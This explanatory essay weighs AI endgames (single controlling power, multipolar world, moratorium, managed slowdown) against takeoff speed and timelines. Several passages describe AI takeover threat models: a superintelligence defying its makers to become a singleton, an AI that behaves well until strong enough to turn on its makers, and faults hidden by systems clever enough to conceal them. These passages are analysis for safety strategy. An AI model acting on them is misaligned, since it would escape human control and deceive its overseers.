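# How takeoff speed and timelines change which AI endgame looks best

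## What an AI endgame is, and what takeoff speed and timelines mean

An AI endgame is a lasting state of the world in which AI poses negligible existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of another catastrophe from which humanity could never recover. People who plan for advanced AI disagree about which endgame to aim for. Some want a single power in charge of the most capable systems, some want several powers that hold each other in check, and others want an enforced halt or a slowdown. Much of this disagreement comes from differing forecasts of timelines and takeoff speed. A timeline is the time from now until AI reaches a stated level, such as being able to do any remote job. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it.

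### Starting from the end state

Most work on AI risk addresses dangers one at a time, such as loss of control over a system or misuse by terrorists. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, argues for first choosing an outcome to aim for. It compares this to chess, where a beginner can memorise every opening trap separately or learn one solid arrangement of pieces that works against most of them. Learning the arrangement is less work and so more likely to succeed. The group also worries about people in the field working against each other. Someone lobbying for a national lead in AI and someone lobbying for a global ban may both believe they are reducing risk while each makes the other's plan harder to carry out.

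Small risks add up over time, so holding the risk of catastrophe at a low level may not be enough. A steady 1% chance of catastrophe each year leaves a 37% chance of getting through one century and less than a 1% chance of getting through five. The first test of an endgame is therefore existential security, which means the risk has to stay negligible indefinitely, or at least long enough for humanity to plan its future with care. Convergence Analysis suggests an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. This is a looser standard than "negligible" suggests. If failure is equally likely every year, an expected wait of 300 years still means about a 28% chance of catastrophe per century. The low end of the range is tolerable only if people use the time to reduce the risk further.

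The group thinks nuclear deterrence fails this test because it works only as long as the leaders of nuclear states behave roughly like rational agents. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but eighty years is short compared with the centuries the test requires.

The second test is preserved optionality, or how free an endgame leaves later generations to change course. A perfectly stable world dictatorship could pass the first test and fail this one. An endgame that passes both keeps a good future possible and gives people time to work out what they want from AI, but it doesn't describe what that future would be.

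### The candidates

One possible endgame is **a single controlling power**, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic would count, and so would a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a self-enforcing moral code that everyone followed, so you can infer very little from the term alone about life under a singleton.

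**Many powers.** In a multipolar endgame, several independent powers hold advanced AI and none can gain by attacking the others. This could be stable because any attack would bring ruinous retaliation (deterrence) or because most attacks would fail (defence). Nuclear weapons offer only deterrence, whereas AI can also strengthen defences such as cybersecurity. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, coined the term "defensive acceleration" for developing and spreading protective technology faster than harmful technology.

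**A moratorium** is an enforced halt to AI development above a set level of capability. Weaker systems remain legal, and humanity can lift the ban later, so a moratorium does well on both tests while it holds.

In a **managed slowdown**, development continues at a limited pace under a verified agreement. Three of OpenAI's leaders once suggested a version of this, a yearly cap on the growth of frontier capability. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* treats whether to slow the whole field as an open question once systems get close to improving themselves. A slowdown fits awkwardly in this list because, unless the permitted pace is close to zero, capability keeps rising and the world eventually has to settle into one of the other arrangements. It mostly gives the world time to choose between them.

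### Four things that often run together

Arguments over these candidates rely heavily on the phrase "fast takeoff", which has more than one meaning. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) describes the debate as a contrast between a breakthrough within a small group and a continuous acceleration spread more widely. This contrast combines speed, continuity and the number of actors, and people often include the timeline as well.

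The timeline depends a great deal on the milestone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years between milestones that sound nearly alike. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one in a survey from the year before. By early 2026, prediction markets and models based on computing power put artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability across most economically valuable work) in the 2030s, and some leaders of AI companies put it one to four years away.

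The older measure of takeoff speed is calendar time. In Bostrom's scheme, as AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* summarises it, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, instead count months as fast and years as slow, so a three-year takeoff is moderate in Bostrom's scheme and slow in theirs. Both schemes also require judging when AI has reached human level and when it has gone far beyond it, which is hard to do precisely.

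Christiano instead defines takeoff speed by economic growth. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The idea is that AI that is merely very useful ought to transform the economy before overwhelmingly powerful AI arrives. "Slow" is relative, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% for the world economy in recent decades.

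AI Impacts checked estimates of historical output for times when the world economy broke this pattern, doubling in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found two cases, neither of them the Industrial Revolution. One fell between 4,000 and 3,000 BC. The other, between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, coincides with the start of farming and is less certain because the records are sparse. A fast takeoff in this sense would be the first such break in about five thousand years.

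*A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a LessWrong post, points out a weakness in this measure. AI can improve gradually and still show up suddenly in economic statistics, because at first it makes up so little of the economy. Suppose, as a made-up example, that AI-driven industry is 1% of world output and quadruples every year while the rest of the economy doesn't grow. If total output starts at 100, it is 103, 115, 163 and 355 over the next four years. The economy more than doubles in the fourth year without ever having doubled before, so it counts as a fast takeoff by Christiano's measure, even though the AI industry grew at the same rate throughout.

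Others measure takeoff speed differently. Tom Davidson's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence uses the number of years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, that the world would make in each calendar year once AI has automated scientists' intellectual work. People using different measures can agree about the future and still disagree about whether to call it fast.

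A takeoff is discontinuous if it includes a sudden leap that earlier trends did not indicate, and continuous if it does not. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes how each might happen. If one missing insight separates pattern-matching from real intelligence, finding it takes AI from far below human level to human level or beyond in a single step. If instead early AI speeds up AI research a little and later AI speeds it up enormously, progress is continuous but very fast near the end. Cotra and Piper, in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, estimate that a lab whose AI could fully replace its employees could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold, and that vastly superhuman systems could follow in under a year.

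The distinction already affects how companies work. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company used to expect AGI to arrive in one discontinuous moment, but now sees it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. Under the old view, OpenAI could only practise for that moment by treating weak systems with outsized caution, which is why it at first withheld its language model GPT-2. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025) complained that the new wording was confusing about how fast OpenAI expected progress to be. The complaint is fair, because developers can learn from each system before building the next if there is no jump, but continuous progress could give them anywhere from ten months to ten years to do so.

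A short timeline can go with smooth progress. In the January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away. By "powerful AI" he means systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners across most relevant fields. The same essay describes a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's cognitive capabilities so far. Amodei told the podcaster Patel the next month, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he expected the effects on the economy to be "extremely fast, but not instant", since even eager companies need time to put new tools to use.

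Even if progress is smooth, one power or many could end up leading. In the same interview, Amodei suggested that certain points along the curve could bring a large military advantage, and that countries would reach them at different times. In *Paths to singleton*, Hoffman describes how many actors could keep up if developers sell their advances or rivals copy them. But if the leading project keeps its advances to itself and uses them to make further improvements, it could pull out of reach without any sudden breakthrough. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think a slow takeoff is more likely to end with many powers, because competitors have time to catch up.

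A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to dominate the world without effective challenge. It differs from a singleton, which an actor might build with such a lead. Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and Convergence Analysis thinks this gave it at least the threat of a decisive advantage. Bertrand Russell proposed using it to force disarmament on everyone outside an American alliance. Albert Einstein rejected a preventive war, expecting even the easiest victory to leave Western Europe in ruins. The United States did not impose a monopoly, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

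Although these four things are separate, forecasts of them tend to move together. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* expects a slower takeoff if AI research becomes fully automated only around 2045, and Planned Obsolescence also pairs slower takeoffs with longer timelines. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to say the reverse in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which prefers short timelines partly because they should make takeoff slower. The two claims are compatible, because Forethought is describing what takeoff would probably be like if full automation came late, while Altman is describing an effect of waiting, which is that chips accumulate and a new system could then use them all at once. Even *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, which makes the strongest case for Altman's position, grants that a long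 timeline with an equally slow takeoff would be safer still, if it were achievable.

### Why the ranking is conditional

Someone who expects ten years of gradual, visible progress, with several countries never more than a few months apart, might reasonably favour a world of many powers with strong defences. If new evidence convinces them that automated research will take one company's AI from human level to far beyond it within weeks, they may start to prefer a moratorium, or a single trustworthy power, even though their values haven't changed. This is why Convergence Analysis thinks a robust plan is probably a set of conditionals, each naming the endgame to pursue in a given scenario and how to pursue it. But as Sarma and colleagues note, two decision-makers who accept identical forecasts can still choose differently, because they weigh security against other goods differently or can tolerate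 different amounts of risk.

It also helps to ask separately how good an endgame would be and how likely anyone is to reach it. If *V* is the worth of an endgame once reached, *p* the chance of reaching it, and *F* the worth of whatever is left if the attempt fails, then the value of aiming for it is

*pV* + (1 − *p*)*F*.

Takeoff speed mostly affects *p*, because treaties take years to negotiate and defences take time to build. As a made-up example, suppose a planner scores a working moratorium at 0.9, a secure multipolar world at 0.7, and failure at zero. With a slow takeoff, the planner gives the moratorium a 40% chance and the multipolar world a 60% chance, so the multipolar world has the higher expected score, 0.42 to 0.36. With a fast takeoff, the chances fall to 20% and 10%, and the moratorium has the higher expected score, 0.18 to 0.07. The ranking changes even though the planner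 values each endgame the same as before.

Counting every failure as zero is a simplification. A failed moratorium attempt might leave the world roughly where it started, while a failed bid for sole control might lead to war or to an AI that nobody controls. Speed can also affect *V*. One commenter on the Convergence Analysis post objected that a truce among several AI powers might last only a few years as the technology keeps advancing. If that is right, a fast takeoff makes a multipolar world both harder to reach and less secure.

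## The case that a fast takeoff favours a single power or a pivotal act

If AI goes from human level to far beyond it within days or weeks, a balance between several AI powers may not have time to form. Some people conclude that one actor will have to take charge, at least briefly. The argument has five steps.

1. Takeoff takes less time than the gap between the leading AI project and the next one.
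2. The leader therefore finishes first and gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. Governments, treaties and defensive technology cannot respond in the time available.
4. Any project that goes through takeoff later could cause a catastrophe, by accident or on purpose.
5. So safety requires someone to use the first lead to stop the rest.

The first three steps come mainly from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the last two from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Bostrom mostly predicts who would end up in control, and thinks the result could be good or bad depending on the kind of singleton. Yudkowsky asks what a careful developer could do with the first powerful AI to keep a later one from killing everyone.

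### From a fast takeoff to a singleton

Bostrom treats the speed of takeoff as a ratio:

*dI*/*dt* = *O*/*R*

Here *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is the skilled effort going into improving it, and *R* is its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. Nobody knows how to measure any of the three, so the equation is mostly useful for organising the question. Once the AI starts supplying the effort itself, a rise in *I* raises *O*, which makes *I* rise faster.

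In one of Bostrom's examples, constant human effort doubles a system's ability every 18 months. Eventually the AI contributes as much to its own improvement as everyone else combined. From that point, the next doubling takes 7.5 months and a thousandfold gain takes just under 18, with the last hundredfold arriving in about two and a half. This depends heavily on the assumption that recalcitrance halves each time ability doubles. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential and the doublings don't keep getting faster. By Bostrom's own definitions, an 18-month takeoff is also only moderate, so the example doesn't support the takeoff of a few days that would make step 1 easy to accept.

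Bostrom looked at past technology races to judge how long a lead might last. According to Katja Grace's summary in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the leader was a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. A takeoff of minutes to days would finish within almost any such gap. A takeoff of several months might or might not, although a leader whose progress is accelerating pulls further ahead.

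Rivals usually catch up by copying or by hiring people away. Bostrom thinks this would work less well against a project run by an AI, whose parts have no private interests and can't be hired away. Christiano doubts a small group could get that far ahead. In a contribution to Grace's post, he points out that new technologies usually spread because their owners gain more by selling them than by hoarding them. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. A commenter replied that the team wouldn't need to outproduce the whole economy, because overpowering the armies of the northern hemisphere might be enough. Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. But the gain required depends on the starting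 budget, and a project that spends $100 billion would need only a hundredfold gain to reach the same level.

Step 3 is hard to dispute if takeoff is that fast. Bostrom thinks that in a takeoff lasting minutes to days, people could do little except carry out plans they had already made. With months or years, they could use existing institutions to respond but wouldn't have time to build new ones. Only a slow takeoff would leave time to negotiate a treaty and work out how to enforce it.

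There is a gap between steps 2 and 5, because people can have the strongest AI without controlling it. Bostrom says the power would lie first in the system itself, which might be able to defy its makers and everyone else. Even if the makers did control it, they might hold back from seizing power. Suppose a hundred people could seize power together. Once sixty of them can push out the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty can do the same to the remaining twenty-five, so each of the hundred has a reason to respect the existing rules. A single AI agent doesn't have this problem, which is one of Bostrom's reasons for thinking a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to turn its advantage into a singleton. The argument is therefore more convincing as a prediction about AI takeover than as a plan for people to follow.

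### A single act

The mildest version of the plan is a pivotal act, after which the actor steps back. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, compares AI research to dealing from a deck with many ordinary cards and a few aces, which stand for superintelligences. A red ace is a good outcome and a black ace is a disaster. Curing cancer would be wonderful but not pivotal, because the dealing would go on. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, but an increase from 50% to 51% would be too small to count. Step 4 follows the same reasoning, since someone will eventually turn over an ace if people keep dealing, and one developer can't prevent that by being careful.

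One of Arbital's examples is a limited AI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed, which would give them about 190 years to work on alignment in a week. Another is an AI that prevents hostile superintelligences from arising, perhaps only for a while. The best-known example, a cruder one, is to build self-replicating nanomachines and use them only to melt all GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI. A wiki page also titled *Pivotal act* traces it to a dialogue between Yudkowsky and the researcher Richard Ngo. This example is best read as an indication of how much power such an act would take.

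A successful pivotal act would preserve optionality, because the world would keep its governments and its disagreements, and later generations could choose another course. But it would provide little security. Factories would replace the melted chips, and every government that had lost its computers would treat the people responsible as enemies. To make the effect last, those people would have to keep destroying chips or stop anyone from making more, which would bring them close to running a world government. The fifty fast researchers avoid this only if they solve alignment and everyone else then adopts their solution.

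The AI also has to be weak enough to trust but strong enough to carry out a pivotal act. Yudkowsky has written that nobody has managed to name an act that a passively safe AI could do, that people can't already do without AI, and that would stop every other AI from destroying the world a year later. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch quotes this in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* and agrees. So the developer needs a powerful AI that is also reliably aligned. A fast takeoff leaves the least time to make sure of that, because by the time a team has learned how a system of one strength behaves, it has a much stronger one.

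Critch agrees with Yudkowsky about the difficulty but opposes the plan, mainly because of what would happen in the years before the act. A company that means to shut down every rival has to recruit people, raise money and build systems with that aim in mind. Other labs and the world's militaries will find out or guess, and then they have good reason to race harder, hide their work or interfere. Critch would rather pursue the same outcome through many institutions at once, with labs showing outsiders what their systems can do and governments taking charge of any enforcement. He admits that this means solving a great many coordination problems, and doesn't say humanity will manage it.

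Some readers objected that companies and countries already have strong reasons to race, so one lab's intentions add little to the pressure. They also thought a lab acting alone was so much more likely to succeed than a coalition of governments that the extra distrust was worth it. Governments know what a dangerous pathogen can do, but they still haven't agreed on a worldwide ban on research that makes pathogens more dangerous.

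A fast takeoff weakens the case for Critch's alternative, since governments can't organise a joint response in a week unless they have prepared one. But a lab can't improvise a pivotal act that quickly either. It would have to plan years ahead, and Critch thinks this planning does the harm. His objection is much weaker against a developer that never planned such an act but discovers that its AI could perform one.

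### A permanent enforcer

In the second version, the actor can't step back. Convergence Analysis uses the name "AI Leviathan" for a well-controlled AI system or AI-assisted agency with the power to enforce existential security. The name comes from the all-powerful sovereign in Thomas Hobbes's political theory. The first actor to develop powerful AI might set one up alone, or several actors might create one by agreement so that they no longer have to fear each other.

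If the system is trustworthy, this is the most secure of the three versions, because it could stop any dangerous project before it started. It also leaves the fewest options for changing course. In the paper that defined the singleton, Bostrom notes that when a country is badly run today, other countries overtake it, some of its people leave, and reformers can point to somewhere better. None of this can happen if the badly run state governs the whole world, and surveillance or mind-control technology could keep such a state in power forever.

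A singleton could be much gentler than that. Bostrom imagines one that enforces a few background rules and that people barely notice from day to day. Samuel Hammond, who wrote the essay series *AI and Leviathan*, fears that an intelligence explosion will lead to either global mass surveillance or the collapse of states. He argues for a "bounded" leviathan that stays under human control. Convergence Analysis points out that malicious or unwise people could then get hold of the controls and undo the protection. This trade-off is real but a matter of degree, because rules that only a large majority of the world could change would be harder to abuse than controls held by one office.

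Bostrom has also written about a superintelligent Leviathan, in a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, but he was describing a later period. By then, the builders might already be superintelligent, and they would be creating an agency to enforce their treaties with each other. Bostrom thinks their competence would greatly improve the odds of designing it well. In a fast takeoff, ordinary people would have to design it beforehand or in a great hurry.

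Convergence Analysis suggests that an AI Leviathan isn't worth it if the first powerful AI is more likely to have bad goals than a moratorium is to succeed without a Leviathan. But if the two successes are equally good and the two failures equally bad, a planner should instead compare the chance that the AI has *good* goals with the chance that the moratorium works. Suppose there's a 30% chance that the AI has bad goals and a 20% chance that a moratorium would work. Under the first rule, the planner would reject the Leviathan, even though it would succeed 70% of the time and the moratorium only 20%. A fast takeoff lowers both chances of success, because it leaves less time to examine the AI and less time to negotiate. Whether it favours the Leviathan depends on which chance falls further.

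### A national project

In the third version, described in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), the US government races to build advanced AI through a National Project, then takes unilateral control of AI development worldwide. The scenario draws on writing by Amodei and by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* made the strategy widely known.

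A government might end up in charge even if nobody planned it. Large powers that saw an intelligence explosion coming might want to monitor the leading projects or take them over, as Grace notes in summarising Bostrom. A company that intended to perform a pivotal act might lose its AI to the state first.

Barnett and Scher list seven things the project has to get right. It has to keep its lead over other countries, keep advanced AI away from terrorists, and avoid a war. It has to keep making progress despite any hardware or software limits, without building a misaligned AI. Then it has to turn better AI into a decisive advantage, and prevent anyone inside the government from using the project to seize power. If each had an independent 90% chance of going well, all seven would go well about 48% of the time. At 80% each, the figure is 21%. The chances aren't really independent, since a long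 lead helps with several of them, but the project still needs all seven.

Barnett and Scher rate a central project as high risk for loss of control of the AI, war and harmful lock-in, but low risk for misuse, because it can limit who gets the technology. They rate an international halt as medium risk for lock-in and low for the other three. These are the judgements of two people who favour a halt, and the ratings leave out the difficulty of bringing one about, which they count as a separate drawback.

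War is a particular problem here because of the assumption of speed. If a rival government expects takeoff to last a few days, it can't wait for takeoff to begin and then respond. It has to act earlier, while it still can, and training a frontier system takes many thousands of chips, which are hard to hide. A belief in fast takeoff can therefore convince one government that it must run the project and convince another that it must attack it. (Some strategists hope to make this threat of sabotage into a stable deterrent.)

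A national lead won't last, so to be secure the project would have to become a permanent enforcer or use its strength to negotiate an arrangement that other countries accept. It starts out better than the Leviathan on optionality, because voters can replace a democratic government unless the project has made that impossible. But most of the world would have no vote. Bostrom observes that the Manhattan Project ultimately answered to the American electorate, then about a tenth of the world's adults.

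### Russell's proposal of 1945

People on both sides of this argument point to the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. Russell's *The Bomb and Civilization*, written shortly after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, contains every part of the modern argument except takeoff. As Convergence Analysis recounts, he wanted an international authority with the sole power to make atomic bombs and with armed control over the world's uranium. He assumed that the Soviet Union and the British Empire would soon start making their own bombs, so the United States would have to force other countries to disarm while it was still ahead. If that took one or two wars, he expected them to be short and a new League of Nations under American leadership to follow.

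One reason not to try it was that the bomb might not have been decisive. Einstein noted that no military leader thought the Soviet Union would surrender without a ground invasion of Europe and Asia, which would have meant heavy losses. A commenter on Grace's post adds that the Soviets had already recovered from losing a great deal of their territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Losing a few more cities might only have led them to send their army across the rest of Europe. The death and suffering would also have been appalling, whatever the military outcome.

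The United States did try to get a similar result by consent. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, it would have given up its monopoly, and a United Nations agency would have controlled uranium mining and nuclear technology. The great powers would have given up their vetoes on nuclear matters, so none of them could block its own punishment. Stalin saw that the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union and refused. This is a discouraging precedent for anyone who hopes the leader in AI will trade its lead for a fair agreement, since the country that was behind saw even a generous offer as a trap.

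Defenders of using a lead can reply that AI might remove the first two obstacles. Bostrom imagines a country so far ahead that it could disarm all the others at the press of a button, without hurting anyone, and then one that persuades the others to disarm. If that country then replaced national rivalries with a fair and representative world government, he isn't sure there would be a cogent moral objection.

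But Russell also expected a quick victory, and the people who would have fought the war did not. A four-year monopoly on a small stock of bombs is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do, and better evidence of how easily a clever person can persuade himself that a temporary lead is enough. Russell later spent decades campaigning for nuclear disarmament, but a world that had acted on his earlier advice might have found it much harder to change course.

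### What speed does to the choice

For the previous section's made-up planner, who counts failure as zero, the best option was worth 0.42 with a slow takeoff (a multipolar world) and 0.18 with a fast one (a moratorium). Suppose the same planner scores a single controlling power at 0.6, marking it down because its mistakes would be hard to reverse. A bid for sole control is then the best choice only if its chance of ending well is above 70% with a slow takeoff, or above 30% with a fast one. The threshold is lower with a fast takeoff only because the alternatives are less likely to work.

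A fast takeoff probably also lowers the bid's own chance of success, because it leaves less time for alignment. Suppose the planner gives the bid a 50% chance in a slow takeoff. If a fast takeoff cuts that to 40%, the bid becomes the best choice even though it's less likely to succeed. If the chance drops to 20%, the bid is the wrong choice at either speed.

Counting every failure as zero also makes the bid for control look better than it should, because a failed bid would probably do more harm than a failed moratorium. If a failed moratorium is worth 0.1 and a failed bid is still worth 0, the moratorium's score in a fast takeoff rises from 0.18 to 0.26, and the bid needs more than a 43% chance of success to beat it. So a fast takeoff makes this endgame good only compared with worse options, and only for a planner who has gathered strong evidence before takeoff begins that the AI will do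 what its makers intend.

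## The case that gradual progress makes defence and many powers workable

Bidding for sole control looked attractive mainly because the alternatives had no time to work. If AI takes years to go from human level to far beyond it, people can study weaker systems first, rivals can keep up with the leader, and protective technology can spread before anyone badly needs it. Some people who expect this kind of takeoff think a world of several AI powers could be reasonably safe.

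### What the extra years supply

Safety researchers have always had to guess what dangerous AI will look like, so work done today may not help with the system that eventually matters. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this problem nearsightedness. In a slow takeoff, researchers would have some years to work with a much better idea of the threat, which could make that work several times as valuable.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord put more weight on the number of people who would start to worry. They imagine public support for safety work matching or exceeding support for work on climate change, and perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as anyone had done before. Some research builds on earlier results, so many people working at once achieve less than fewer people working the same total hours over decades. They expect the amount of extra work to outweigh this. "Hundreds" is a guess with no model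 behind it, but the argument would still hold with a much smaller number.

Christiano's 2018 essay gives a reason to expect a period of warning. Many people are trying to build powerful AI, and a slightly worse version of almost anything is easier to build. So before anyone has an AI that is excellent at improving AI, someone will probably have one that is mediocre at it but still worth using. If that's right, the most dangerous systems will arrive after AI has already changed the world drastically, when governments are alarmed and defenders have good AI of their own. A plan that relies on a small team surprising everyone with a pivotal act would not fit those conditions.

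Speed also affects who does the safety work, as Buck Shlegeris argues in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*. In a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it does now, so the people who already worry about it will have to do most of the research. In a slow one, weaker systems have many of the same faults as later, more powerful ones, and companies put their own engineers to work on them. The people who worried early can then do more good by working out which parts of the problem companies will neglect. Shlegeris gives the example of using current AI systems to help check the answers of new ones. This once looked like a specialist's proposal, but companies will obviously do a simple version of it, though it's less obvious that they will push the method as far as safety requires.

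Gradual progress helps only if early warnings reveal the faults that will matter later. Companies will fix a fault that appears in weak systems and annoys customers. They may never see one that appears only once a system is clever enough to hide it, and years of trouble-free use could make anyone who still worries look like an alarmist. Small steps can also add up to a large risk. If a company makes fifty upgrades and each has an independent 1% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 40%. The hope is that engineers who change only a little at a time will notice trouble sooner, making the total risk of the fifty upgrades lower than the risk of one big leap.

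Competitors also need time to catch up. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think commercial developers would probably license out copies of their AI while other companies brought their own versions up to standard. They aren't sure that an outcome with many powers is good overall. It would at least keep something close to the existing balance of power while safety work continued, and the world wouldn't depend on a single system. An AI that behaves well only until it is strong enough to turn on its makers would be a catastrophe if it ran everything, but a dozen peers may be able to contain it.

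### Where each plan could run out of time

**Defensive acceleration** is the most decentralised plan. In the 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Buterin argued that free and peaceful societies do best where defending is easier than attacking, as in Switzerland, whose mountains make it hard to invade. Technology can also make defence easier. Better air filtering and faster vaccine development would make an engineered plague less deadly, and more secure software would leave hackers less to exploit. An air filter protects everyone in the room, so nobody has to decide which country deserves protection.

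Adoption is the slow step in defence. An attacker needs a weapon that works once, but a defence protects a society only after most of its members have installed it, usually by choice and out of ordinary budgets. *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the two companies and more than 100 others warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. The likely targets included hospitals and water treatment plants, which usually take longer than that to replace their computers.

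Buterin, the best-known advocate of defensive acceleration, thinks it might need a fallback if takeoff is fast. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he discussed giving governments the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment, so that everyone else could prepare. He would resort to this only if milder measures, such as making companies liable for harm, looked too weak.

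**Cooperative development** relies more on governments. Several developers keep building advanced AI under shared safety rules, and the more careful ones use trusted systems for protective work before less careful ones reach the same capability. Those systems might look for security holes, design treatments for new diseases, test other AI systems for hidden faults, or help governments see where a dispute is heading. The plan doesn't require anyone to dominate. It assumes that dangerous capabilities will eventually spread, so it aims for careful developers to reach them long before careless ones do.

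The slow step here is agreeing on the rules. Governments have to settle which tests a system must pass, who may inspect it, and what happens to a developer that fails, and then persuade other countries to apply something similar. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act came into force in August 2024. In between, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original draft had barely considered. AI advisers might speed up the drafting, but they can't do much to help rival governments trust each other sooner.

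**Deterrence by sabotage** requires less trust. Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) describe it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) as "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one state tries to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals wreck the project, first with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. The threat of sabotage deters states from trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think something like this deterrence already exists because AI projects are so easy to damage. They want to make it more stable, for instance by having states explain in advance what would provoke an attack and build their data centres away from cities.

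The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the timing is different. A country with nuclear submarines can retaliate after an attack. Saboteurs have to act before the rival's AI is strong enough to stop them. If *W* is the time between a breakthrough and that moment, the threat is credible only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to sabotage < *W*.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a government's spies need two months to notice a breakthrough, the government needs two weeks to decide, and its saboteurs need another two weeks to act, about three months in all. If *W* is a year, the government has time to spare. If *W* is one month, it acts far too late, and there is again pressure to attack early.

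Detection is the hardest part to speed up. Satellites can photograph a new data centre but not a better training method, and a company whose AI has begun improving itself might look from outside like any other company doing well. Gradual progress gives spies more time to find out, but it also makes an attack harder to justify. If a rival's AI gets 5% better every month, no single month stands out as the time to bomb the project. The threat of attack works best when a rival's progress is slow enough to detect in time but abrupt enough to justify a war.

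### The hurry to replace weak encryption

A small version of the race between attack and defence is under way in cryptography. On 5 December 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them in "recent months", while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing a bug in one program won't remove them. The remedy is to switch to post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of methods that relies on different mathematics and was designed to withstand quantum computers.

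Outsiders don't know how bad the weaknesses are. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, notes that neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards or said whether the discoveries break them or only weaken the assumptions behind them. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collects the best guesses. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptographic library, inferred from the official guidance that the undisclosed discovery may be an attack on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that one such curve was "broken", though cryptographers use that word even for weaknesses that most people wouldn't call a break. Separately, Anthropic published papers on 30 November about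 the mathematics behind the post-quantum methods. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, assessed that research and remained confident in its new standards.

The companies have not disclosed the exact discovery dates, so "recent months" is the best figure for how long the weaknesses took to find. A more precise figure is available for an earlier case. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes several attacks, including one on HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard. The model needed about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. HAWK was probably an easier target than methods in use for decades, because nobody was using it yet and new candidates have had less scrutiny.

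Defence takes much longer. NIST asked cryptographers for post-quantum methods in 2016 and published its first finished standards in 2024. Cloudflare (2025), which runs one of the largest networks on the internet, reported that by late October 2025 post-quantum encryption protected most of the traffic that people sent through it. This was easier than upgrading digital signatures or securing old equipment that nobody can update, because a few browser makers and Cloudflare could turn the encryption on for everyone.

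Official deadlines have allowed for this. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order in June 2026 moved the deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030, and that Google had set itself a deadline of 2029. In October, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) laid out NIST's approach for everyone else. *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the agency planned to disallow the old methods only after 2035. About 35,700 hours separate the joint statement from the end of 2030, roughly 600 times as long as the model spent on HAWK.

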